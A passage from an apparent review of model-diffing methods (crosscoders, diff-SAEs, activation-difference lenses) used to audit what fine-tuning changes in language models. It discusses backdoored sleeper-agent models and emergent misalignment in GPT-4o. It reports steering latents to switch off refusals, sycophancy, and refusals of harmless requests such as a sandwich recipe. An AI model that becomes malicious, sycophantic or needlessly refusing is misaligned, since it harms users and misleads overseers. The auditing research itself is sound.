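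In a further run, the team tested what the crosscoder fails to capture by keeping the base reconstruction and replacing the base model's error with the chat model's. With either crosscoder, this closed slightly more of the gap over full answers than the chat reconstruction had. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the later layers do not respond to the two parts independently. An auditor who read every latent in the dictionary would therefore still miss information that shapes most of the chat model's answer. On the early tokens, the error closed less than half as much of the gap as the reconstruction, so the dictionary describes how an answer begins much better than how it continues. SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two activations leave less of the behaviour in their error.

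### What the chat-only latents respond to

The 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are much easier to interpret than the 3,176 from L1. Minder and colleagues measured this by having Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from text that activated it, then scoring how well the description distinguished new activating examples from similar passages that didn't activate the latent. Among the L1 latents, those that looked most like products of Shrinkage and Decoupling got clearly lower scores. The 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK latents scored about equally well throughout, and about as well as the cleanest L1 latents.

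For some latents, the researchers also wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one respect:

| What the latent responds to | Prompt with a strong response | Strength | Contrasting prompt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions to the model | When were you scared? | 57.1 | When are people scared? | 15.7 |
| Information the model cannot have | What is the current gold price? | 52.4 | What determines the current gold price? | 0 |
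| Requests for detail | A detailed recipe for apple cake | 82.2 | A one-sentence recipe for apple cake | 0 |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise this text | 100.6 | Critique this text | 16.7 |

These contrasts are better evidence than a list of the passages where a latent fires most, because they rule out simpler explanations, such as that the second latent just responds to the subject of gold. Other latents fire when the user states something false, leaves out information the model needs, asks the model to rewrite a text, or has just told a joke.

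Several latents concern different aspects of refusal rather than a single "refuse" concept. One fires on a request for instructions to build a bomb. Another doesn't fire on that request but does when a user says he really doesn't like French people. A third responds to sensitive subjects generally. A fourth fires only after the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is.

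The team steered the chat model with two of these latents while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for harmful instructions turned up, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes turned up, it output a warning that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese. The two latents had different effects, but this is only one prompt, and the stereotype latent had to be set to five times its highest natural strength to work well.

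The roughly 15 latents described are a selection from the 134, but they show how useful the norm score is in practice. In the L1 crosscoder, the latent for requests beyond the model's knowledge ranked 2,598th by that score. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the latent for information that the model cannot have ranked third, with a score of 0.945. The highest score was 0.953, for a latent that detects false statements. Even that latent's base direction is about 9 per cent as long as its chat direction, so none of the BatchTopK chat-only latents has a base direction of exactly zero.

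### The role of control tokens

About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on control tokens, which the paper calls template tokens. The latent that fires after a refusal has 97 per cent of its activations on these tokens. Control tokens come between the user's request and the model's answer, so the model could plausibly use them to collect information for the answer before it starts writing.

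Minder and colleagues tested their importance without using a dictionary at all. They gave the chat model's later layers its own activations on control tokens and the base model's activations on every other token. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the early tokens. This was as good as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents, or slightly better. (The team left the first token of each answer out of all these averages because the chat model predicts it directly from a control token, which would have given this test an unfair advantage.)

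Much of the difference between the two models' behaviour therefore passes through a few positions in each conversation. Leong and colleagues had independently found that chat models' safety mechanisms rely heavily on the same positions. A researcher could find a good part of the difference by looking only at these positions, and a crosscoder trained on text without control tokens would probably miss that part.

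But part of the gap may arise because the base model handles the control tokens poorly. If so, replacing its activations at those tokens would improve the predictions even if both models had the concepts the conversation calls for. Running the same test on conversations with plain-text speaker labels would help separate the two effects.

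## Competition for dictionary space and latents reserved for one model

BatchTopK makes the chat-only label more reliable, but a concept can only get a label if the crosscoder learns a latent for it. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and one shared by both models usually lowers the training loss more than one used by a single model. The crosscoder can therefore miss concepts that only the chat model has, or combine several of them in one latent. This problem is separate from Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling, and removing the L1 penalty does not fix it.

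### Why a shared latent wins the place

Minder and colleagues illustrate the bias with two latents competing for one place in the BatchTopK selection. The shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. The exclusive latent lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. Training favours the shared latent, although the exclusive one lowers the loss more in its own model.

The L1 penalty reduces the shared latent's advantage because it applies to that latent twice, once for each model's direction. If each direction added a penalty of 0.1, the net gain would be 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 for the shared latent and 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the exclusive one. With a penalty of 0.3, the net gains would be 0.6 and 0.7, so training would favor the exclusive latent. BatchTopK counts either latent only once, so with these numbers it would always favor the shared one. Using BatchTopK to correct false labels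 may therefore strengthen the bias against exclusive latents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found the problem earlier in L1 crosscoders. When they compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of the exclusive latents responded to passages with nothing obvious in common. They attribute this to competition for dictionary entries, because a latent that reduces the error by more than it adds in penalty has twice the net gain if it serves two models instead of one.

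Suppose that a dictionary has one entry left, and that a well-fitting latent gains 0.5 per token in each model it serves:

| Candidate for the last entry | Tokens | Net gain per token | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms, in both models | 45 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 45 |
| Requests for a summary, in the chat model only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Requests for a rewrite, in the chat model only | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
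| Both kinds of request in one latent | 120 | 0.4 | 48 |

The combined latent fits each kind of request less well than a latent for one kind would, so it gains less per token. But it fires twice as often, and it is the only chat-only candidate that beats the acronym latent. A researcher reading its top passages would find two subjects mixed together.

The doubling argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It implies that an exclusive latent must be about twice as active as a shared one to be equally useful, but the difference in the Claude models is tenfold.

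### A test with known concepts

To check the explanation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from concepts they had specified themselves. They knew which concepts both models had and could vary how crowded the dictionary was:

| Shared concepts | Exclusive concepts per model | Total | Latents in the dictionary | Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones |
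|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 450 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,024 | Yes |

The difference in firing rates disappeared when the dictionary had about nine latents for every true concept and returned when it had about one and a half. This supports the crowding explanation, although even the smaller dictionary had more latents than there were concepts. Dictionaries for real language models are probably far more crowded. The team believes that even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of covering all the concepts in the models they were trained on.

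The artificial models also reproduced the three clusters of direction lengths and the spread of cosine similarities among shared latents, but not the near-equal numbers of exclusive latents that Anthropic keeps finding in its own model pairs. When the team gave one artificial model more exclusive concepts than the other, the crosscoder's counts of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. The open replication on Gemma had also found unequal numbers, so the team suspects that something about Claude or its training set-up causes the equality.

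One possible cause was the large share of chat transcripts in the training text, which might produce latents about chatbots on both sides. Training on pretraining text alone cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent, but they were split just as evenly between the two sides.

The remaining explanation, which the team simulated, is that the two models share concepts but activate them on partly different text. It also fits an observation from the real models, that the interpretable exclusive latents on the two sides tended to fire in similar contexts. If it is right, equal counts suggest that many exclusive latents are paired versions of concepts that both models have, rather than concepts that one model lacks.

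### Designated shared latents

The team's remedy was to give shared content a cheaper place to go. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as designated shared latents, and forced each of these to have the same direction in both models. They also reduced its penalty. With S as the designated group and F as all the others, the penalty becomes:

λ_S Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖ (over S) + λ_F Σ f_i(x) (‖d_(i,base)‖ + ‖d_(i,chat)‖) (over F)

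The reduced weight λ_S is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F. As written, the formula also counts the length of a designated latent's direction once instead of twice. For a latent with strength 1 and directions of length 1, the penalty is 2λ_F if it is an ordinary latent shared by both models and 0.1λ_F to 0.2λ_F if it is designated, which is 10 to 20 times less. Designated latents can therefore fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, so the ordinary latents are under less pressure to do so.

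After this change, the exclusive latents on the base and helpful-only pair fired about as often as the shared ones. Most of the exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The same change produced the 90 per cent result on the sleeper agent.

The drop in firing rates is weak evidence by itself, because the team chose the group's size and penalty to bring the two rates together. The clearer meanings are better evidence because the loss doesn't directly reward them, but the team reports them only as an impression from reading latents. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. If those latents are paired versions of the same concepts, the remedy made them easier to interpret but no more exclusive to one model.

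Minder and colleagues attacked the bias more directly, with the variant of BatchTopK in which each model selects its own latents. It ranks them separately for each model m:

v_i,m(x) = f_i(x) ‖d_(i,m)‖

With 0.6 against 1.0, the exclusive latent now ranks first in its own model. But the variant produced more Latent Decoupling and no more chat-specific latents, so Minder and colleagues concluded that the bias towards shared latents helps prevent false chat-only ones. Weakening that bias adds more candidates, including latents for concepts that the other model also has.

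### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

In February 2026, Thomas Jiralerspong, a research fellow at Anthropic, and Trenton Bricken, who had worked on stage-wise diffing, took this approach further in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Before training, their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into one part for model A, one for model B, and one for both.

Anthropic compares the ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must translate every word. Such a dictionary would translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The new design adds a section for words found only in French and another for words found only in English.

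A latent reserved for model A takes its strength from A's activations alone and helps to rebuild A's activations alone:

ĥ_A = Σ f_i(x) d_(i,A) + b_A, summed over A's latents and the shared ones

ĥ_B = Σ f_i(x) d_(i,B) + b_B, summed over B's latents and the shared ones

B's reconstruction error does not affect A's reserved latents, so training cannot turn them into shared ones. In the earlier example, the acronym latent would gain only 22.5 in an entry reserved for the chat model, because its benefit to the base model would not count. A latent for either kind of request would gain 30 and rank above it. Merging the two kinds of request into one latent would still be worthwhile if reserved entries were scarce, so the number of reserved entries matters.

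Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three designs on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, including about 51 exclusive to each model. They also scrambled and shifted the concept directions in the second model to imitate two unrelated architectures. They counted a concept as recovered if any latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the new design had the shortest delay. These results are consistent with the crowding explanation in a test where the right answer is known.

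However, the new design also usually produced more false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a dangerous latent is worse for an auditor than reading a harmless one.

The comparison also tests a modified version of Anthropic's earlier remedy. The version adapted to BatchTopK designates 10 per cent of the dictionary, where the original designated about 4 per cent, and lets twice as many of the designated latents be active.

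### Diffs between unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken then used the design to compare models from different companies, which earlier crosscoder work had not attempted. Such models may split the same text into different tokens, such as "1989" in one model and "198" and "9" in the other. The researchers widened the shorter stretch of text until the two matched, then paired the activations at the last token of each stretch. This worked on about 99 per cent of a sample of texts.

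The procedure skips control tokens because two unrelated models don't share a set of them. In Gemma, much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour passed through the control token positions, so a diff that skips them could miss much of how two chat models differ.

The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, both chat models. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with about 6,550 reserved for each model. To check that the shared latents matched concepts across the two models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder. They translated it into Qwen's activations using the 10 shared latents most closely aligned with it. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it sycophantic too.

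The researchers call one of Qwen's reserved latents "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but it gave an account of them when the latent was turned down and produced government propaganda when it was turned up. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poor countries.

A latent reserved for Llama represented American exceptionalism. Turning it up led the model to assert that the United States is superior to other countries, while turning it down had no clear effect. Over 30 prompts for each latent, steering changed the relevant model's answers steadily but barely affected the other model's.

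The ordinary crosscoder found less. It had a latent for authoritarian governments, with China as a main example, but 1,897 others ranked as more exclusive to Qwen. A researcher who read only the first 1,310, the number in the smallest reserved part that the team tried, would have missed it. The dedicated design did not find everything every time either. The team trained it five times, once each with 1 and 3 per cent of the dictionary reserved for each model, and three times with 5 per cent:

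| Concept | Found by the ordinary crosscoder (one run) | Found by the dedicated design (five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | No | 4 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | 3 |
| Hong Kong's political status | No | 2 |
| Taiwan's political status | No | 2 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | 1 |

The matches between runs are loose, although Anthropic calls the first two results reasonably consistent. In one run the latent counted as CCP alignment responded to Chinese human rights issues, and in another to oppression and censorship under communist governments generally. An auditor who trained the crosscoder only once might find only part of what was there and would have no way to know what was missing.

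The second pair was GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 reasoning model. A CCP alignment latent appeared again, in the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS had a latent that made it claim to be ChatGPT when turned up, and another that controlled copyright refusals. When the copyright latent was turned down, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" but invented most of them. Turning the latent up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

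The copyright latent is the most useful finding for judging the method, because the researchers had not known that the models differed over copyright. DeepSeek's model readily attempts requests for copyrighted material, so the diff had identified a real difference in behaviour. The researchers did expect to find something like CCP alignment, because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

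### Exclusive by design

In the dedicated design, the researcher sets each reserved latent's direction for the other model to zero in advance. In an ordinary crosscoder, a zero-length direction results from training, although the L1 penalty can distort it. The roughly 6,550 latents reserved for Qwen would all have a Llama direction of length zero even if the two models were identical, so neither their number nor their relative norm difference is evidence about the models.

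Other evidence is needed, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. Without using the crosscoder, they train a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, then use it to translate a latent's direction. They steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Claude rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating.

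The reserved latents' scores were heavily skewed towards 5, the maximum. Scores for the ordinary crosscoder's 500 most lopsided latents for each model were more mixed, with many at 1. Shared latents scored almost the same in the two designs. The reserved latents therefore transfer less well between models, but the other model may still have the concept.

A random sample of latents with the top score makes this doubtful. Those reserved for Llama included latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and those reserved for Qwen included latents for leap years and dowries. Yet Qwen very likely has a concept of hiking trails, and Llama very likely has one of leap years.

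A latent can get the top score because the translation fails. In one published example, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user", and the judge rated the effects as completely different. Qwen repeated the same phrase when steered with a translated latent about legal problems. This may be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. Another possible cause is that the translation formula, as printed, adds the map's constant offset to every direction, which would make the translations of unrelated latents point partly the same way.

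The test that found the CCP latent had almost no effect on Llama has a similar weakness. A latent reserved for Qwen has no direction in Llama, so the researchers presumably had to translate the Qwen direction for use in Llama.

The reserved parts also contain obvious duplicates. Over 9,000 of the reserved latents in the Llama and Qwen diff were active and interpretable, too many to read by hand, so the researchers had Claude flag those related to harmful content or behaviour, which left 602. Most concerned subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a close counterpart reserved for the other model. Both models also refused requests on these subjects in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler possibility is Latent Decoupling, in which one concept is stored twice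 because the design does not allow latents in the reserved parts to merge.

They found no such duplicates for the political latents. Llama had no reserved latent for Chinese government narratives, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism. That makes these latents more credible than most, but Llama could still represent Chinese government narratives in the shared part of the dictionary, or across several latents.

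Latent Scaling is not a reliable check here because its formula assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing in both models. That is reasonable for a base model and its chat version, but not for Llama and Qwen. A researcher could instead train a simple classifier on Llama's activations to predict when Qwen's CCP latent fires. If the classifier succeeded, it would show that Llama's activations contain the information, whichever part of the dictionary the latent came from.

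Anthropic describes the CCP alignment latent as "absent in the American models we compared them against". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* makes a narrower claim, that Qwen has a distinct direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. The paper does not suggest that Llama lacks the concept, which a model could represent without a dedicated direction.

Even the latent's name, "alignment", comes from the steering results. The latent fires most on passages about Chinese human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, and these subjects surely appear in Llama's training data too. The experiments show that this direction controls how Qwen writes about them. That is a difference in how the two models use what they learned rather than in what they learned, though it may matter more to an auditor.

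The design is also less suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the original task of crosscoder diffing. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of nearly identical latents with one for each model, much like those Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. Shportko and colleagues did isolate latents for tool use with a crosscoder that reserved some latents for each model, so the difficulty may depend on the kind of fine-tuning. But two versions of one model share most of their concepts, and thousands of reserved latents leave a lot of room to store those concepts twice.

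## Dictionaries trained on activation differences

Most of a crosscoder's dictionary represents concepts that both models share, which a diff is meant to leave out. Reserving latents for one model reduces this problem. A diff-SAE avoids it more simply, because researchers subtract one model's activations from the other's and train the dictionary on the result.

### Subtracting first

For each token, the input is the chat activation minus the base activation at the same layer:

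δ(x) = h_chat(x) − h_base(x)

An ordinary SAE then learns to rebuild this difference from a few directions:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · δ(x) + b_i)

δ̂(x) = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

In the earlier toy case, a request in French for help with a crime had base activation (3, 0) and chat activation (3, 4). The difference is (0, 4). The French content cancels out, and the dictionary needs only a refusal latent.

In Kumar's small backdoored model, the difference between its activations and the original's amounted to between 0.6 and 5.3 per cent of the activation variance, depending on the layer. A crosscoder could therefore explain 90 per cent of the variance in both models and capture nothing about the backdoor, whereas a diff-SAE has only the effects of fine-tuning to explain.

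Each latent in these dictionaries has one direction instead of two, so researchers can't rank latents by relative norm difference. They use Latent Scaling or the latents' effect on the model's predictions instead.

Subtraction also loses information. The difference (0, 4) would also result from a base activation of (3, 5) and a chat activation of (3, 9), where the base model already had a strong concept of refusal. Latent Scaling can distinguish these cases because it uses the original activations. Its ratio is 0 / 4 = 0 in the first case and 5 / 9 ≈ 0.56 in the second.

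However, a diff-SAE can make a rotated concept look chat-specific. Suppose fine-tuning turns a concept's activation from (5, 0) to (4, 3), which has the same length. A crosscoder can store this as one shared latent with two directions, but a diff-SAE needs a latent for the difference, (−1, 3). That latent's coefficient is −0.5 for the base model and 0.5 for the chat model, a ratio of −1. Counting every latent with a ratio below 0.3 as chat-specific would include this one, although the concept is equally strong in both models.

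Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if the entries of the two activation vectors correspond. They roughly do for a base model and its chat version, but not for Llama and Qwen, so a diff-SAE could not have made the comparisons in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

In mid-2025, the team that had proposed the BatchTopK correction tried a diff-SAE on the middle layer of the same Gemma models. Their report, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, is a forum post and gives less detail than a paper would. But its result went against the method they had just recommended. They used the KL test, which adds selected latents to the base model's activations and measures how much of the gap in predictions this closes:

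| Dictionary | Whole reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Latents with a ratio below 0.3 | Latents with a ratio below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| SAE trained on the chat model | not given | not given | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | over 40% | about 60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | not given | 37% | 55% |

The crosscoder's error carried as much of the behaviour as its reconstruction did. The diff-SAE left far less in its error.

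The last row is a control for dictionary size. The larger diff-SAE had many more latents with low ratios than the crosscoder, and it might have done better only for that reason. The small diff-SAE had only as many latents as Gemma's activations have dimensions, with the same limit of 100 active latents per token. It still recovered 82 per cent of the gap when all its latents were used, so dictionary size does not explain the advantage.

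Part of the explanation lies in how the test works. Call the crosscoder's two reconstruction errors e_base and e_chat. The test adds the reconstructed difference to the base activation, so the result misses the chat activation by e_chat − e_base. The squared miss is:

‖e_chat − e_base‖² = ‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² − 2 e_chat · e_base

Crosscoder training minimises the first two terms and ignores the third. If both errors have length 1, they cancel when they point the same way, making the reconstructed difference exact, but give an error of length 2 when they point in opposite directions. The crosscoder's loss is the same in both cases. A diff-SAE trains on the whole expression, so the test favours it. That advantage seems fair if the goal is to learn why two models behave differently, but it is not evidence that the diff-SAE's latents are easier to interpret or that their concepts are new.

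A team member gives this identity in a reply under the post and suggests adding the third term to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight, though they had not tried it. *Delta-Crosscoder* later added a loss on the difference, which it calculates from the non-shared latents alone.

The team describes the diff-SAE's chat-specific latents as highly interpretable and gives examples, but no interpretability score. The diff-SAE had many more of these latents than the crosscoder. They fired about as often as other latents, while the crosscoder's chat-specific latents fired unusually often. However, some of the extra latents could be rotated concepts, since the team does not explain in the post how it treats negative ratios.

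### An SAE trained on the chat model

The chat-model SAE in the table is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model's activations. The team then used Latent Scaling to measure how much of each latent also appears in the base model. Because the SAE is trained without the base model, training doesn't favor concepts that the two models share. This SAE also yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the team found them just as interpretable as the diff-SAE's.

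The chat-model SAE can miss a change when chat tuning reuses an existing concept. Suppose both models use a concept on 1,000 tokens, and chat tuning extends it to another 100. The SAE has one latent that fires on all 1,100, so the ratio is 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.91 and the latent looks shared, even if the chat model has started to refuse on those 100 tokens. A crosscoder might give them a separate latent, and in the activation differences used to train a diff-SAE, the concept appears mainly on those tokens. This may be one reason why the chat-model SAE's low-ratio latents closed so little of the gap.

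### From a diverging prediction to a latent

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda trained a diff-SAE on the same layer at about the same time, with 18,000 latents, in a two-week project. Instead of asking which latents are new, they started from places where the two models disagree:

1. They pick a token where the KL divergence between the base and chat predictions is high.
2. For each latent, they calculate how quickly that divergence falls as they add a little of its direction to the base model's activation. This is the derivative of the divergence with respect to λ in h_base + λd.
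3. They take the latent with the most negative derivative.

In one example, the chat model was refusing to translate an inappropriate phrase. It wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase 92 per cent of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, but 71 per cent of the time when it continued from "you", so this word accounts for part of the refusal. Adding the chosen latent's direction raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence.

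They also ran the search in reverse, starting with a latent and collecting the tokens where it ranked in the top three. They then listed which words the chat model favoured or avoided there. One latent seemed to make the word "concerns" less likely. They tested it on a hybrid that used the base model up to the middle layer and the chat model after it. In 1,000 attempts at completing an assistant's offer to help "with any questions", the hybrid added "or concerns" 42 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when the latent was turned up.

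That latent suppresses a phrase, an effect that a researcher reading only the passages where it fires could easily miss. Two others affected role-play and expressions of uncertainty. The researchers present these results as preliminary, and there are few examples. But the pipeline does not require concepts to be labeled as new, so it can still find one that the chat model merely uses more.

### Tied crosscoders and the reuse of old concepts

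The tied crosscoder, another alternative from early 2025, tackles reuse directly. An ordinary crosscoder gives a concept one strength for both models. The tied version gives it three, one shared and one for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ (f_(i,shared) + f_(i,base)) d_(i,base)

ĥ_chat = Σ (f_(i,shared) + f_(i,chat)) d_(i,chat)

If refusal has strength 2 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, the shared strength can be 2 and the chat-specific strength 3. The same concept can also be active on a token in one model and inactive in the other. Training penalizes the separate strengths more than the shared one, so that the crosscoder uses them only where the models differ.

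Its designer trained 16,384 such groups on the Gemma pair and compared where each part fired. In one group, the chat part fired when the assistant refused a request. The base part, run on ordinary web and book text, fired on passages where people refused requests and declined to answer questions. In another group, the chat part again fired on refusals, while the base part fired on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that chat tuning built the assistant's refusals from several kinds of refusal the base model had already learned.

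No concept appeared to be entirely new, since in every group whose chat part fired at all, the shared part fired on more tokens. However, the penalty pushes the crosscoder towards this result. The designer tried only one penalty setting and suspected that a weaker one might uncover new concepts. The separate parts of a group also don't have to mean the same thing. If the shared part rarely fires, they are linked only by being assigned to the same group.

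A small experiment with a known change supports the idea behind the design. The designer fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on passages where the next word was "blue" or "green", but swapped the two colours in half the answers for one copy. This taught that copy a stronger link between two concepts it already had. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two copies then produced a blue-and-green latent for each that appeared to be exclusive to that copy, though the two latents had nearly identical directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

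### OpenAI's diff with an existing SAE

If fine-tuning mostly reuses old concepts, a dictionary of old concepts might be enough. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on versions of GPT-4o that showed emergent misalignment, meaning they had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as 6,000 car maintenance questions with wrong answers.

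The team trained a single SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's pretraining text. They ran it on the model before and after the narrow training, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the malice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that most increased misalignment in the original model when turned up. Turning these 10 down also reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

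The strongest of the 10 latents activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team calls it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others relate to sarcasm. Across the fine-tuning topics the team examined, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation was enough on its own to separate the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment test still scored zero. Misalignment became visible at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

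The search depended on already knowing the misbehaviour, which both the prompts and the steering test targeted. When the team ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor reading that list might have noticed them. But Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case, because the training was brief and the misbehaviour was obvious. They suggest that longer fine-tuning might require crosscoders.

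An attempt on Gemma bears out the caution. The team behind *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* applied a base-model SAE to the chat model's activations and ranked its latents by Latent Scaling. The supposedly chat-specific latents were not interpretable. They offer several possible reasons:

- Control tokens may have disturbed the activations.
- OpenAI's filtering by steering may be essential.
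- The difference between a base and a chat model may be too large.
- Their SAE may have been too small or poorly trained.
- They had included chat data in its training, while OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The size of the difference seems the most important of these. OpenAI's "before" model was already a finished chat model, so OpenAI's two versions differed much less than Gemma's. The failure is also some evidence against the reuse account, which predicts that a low ratio in a base-model SAE should mark an old concept that the chat model uses on new text. The tied crosscoder seemed to find many such concepts. But the evidence isn't strong, because the failure has so many possible technical causes.

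### Later changes to the ranking

A latent can rise sharply after fine-tuning without causing the behaviour that worries an auditor. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by an estimate of their causal effect on an answer:

A_i = −(g · d_i) ((a − ā) · d_i)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's log-loss. The first factor estimates how much more likely the answer becomes as the activation's component along the latent's direction grows. The second factor measures how far that component exceeds its average. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda's derivative corresponds to the first factor alone, so it identifies latents that could change the prediction, whether or not they were active.

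For a model trained on inaccurate health information, the researchers compared 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers to the same prompts. The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by rise in activation, and had a larger average effect. The same was true for a model that validated users' beliefs too readily. The researchers expect ranking by rise in activation to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, such as ordinary chat tuning. But attribution needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can only help explain faults that are already known.

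*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) keeps the ranking by activation but replaces the original model as the reference with a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. This should cancel out latents that rise only because both models have seen a lot of medical text, for example.

Few comparisons from 2026 test the diff-SAE's lead on Gemma, and none clearly overturns it. Kumar also found that the diff-SAE did better, but he compared it only with a weak L1 crosscoder and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* compares its method with other crosscoders and with one technique that uses no dictionary, but not with a diff-SAE.

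Two models can also be compared using only their written answers, which takes less compute and needs no access to either model's activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two such methods. In the first, a language model proposes the differences. In the second, Llama 3.3 70B reads the answers, and an SAE on Llama's activations is used to find latents that fire more often for one model's answers than for the other's. According to the title, the first method, which is simpler, is competitive. Neither method could have detected the rise in GPT-4o's toxic persona latent at 5 per cent bad data unless the answers had already begun to change.

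## Controlled tests on narrow fine-tunes since late 2025

By mid-2025, researchers had tried several kinds of dictionary on the same two Gemma models, and each gave a different account of what chat tuning had changed. Latent Scaling and KL recovery could compare the dictionaries on particular properties. Neither could show which one had missed the least, because chat tuning has no answer key. Some researchers therefore went back to planted fine-tunes, with a wider range of behaviours than in the sleeper-agent tests. They usually start from a finished chat model and train it further on a narrow set of examples. Four kinds recur:

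- **False facts:** the model trains on synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake.
- **Secret word:** the model learns to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it.
- **Subliminal learning:** the model trains on nothing but sequences of numbers and comes to prefer cats.
- **Emergent misalignment:** the model trains on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and becomes broadly malicious, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's experiments.

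### Reading an average difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such changes are often visible without any dictionary. Their team overlaps with the one that proposed the BatchTopK correction. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tune. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples:

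δ̄_j = average of [h_(tuned,j) − h_(original,j)], for each position j

Averaging tends to cancel the parts of the change that vary from text to text, leaving the part that is always present. The researchers call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

The researchers read the average, δ̄, with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which gave clearer results. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each word, as in "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄, and the model then tends to continue with a word for what the vector represents. For a model taught false baking facts, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the most revealing position for each model, 20 to 80 per cent of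 the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tune.

The team also steered the fine-tuned model with the average, adding it at every token position while the model answered 20 everyday prompts. They used the highest strength that kept the text coherent. When they asked the finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

### What an agent could work out

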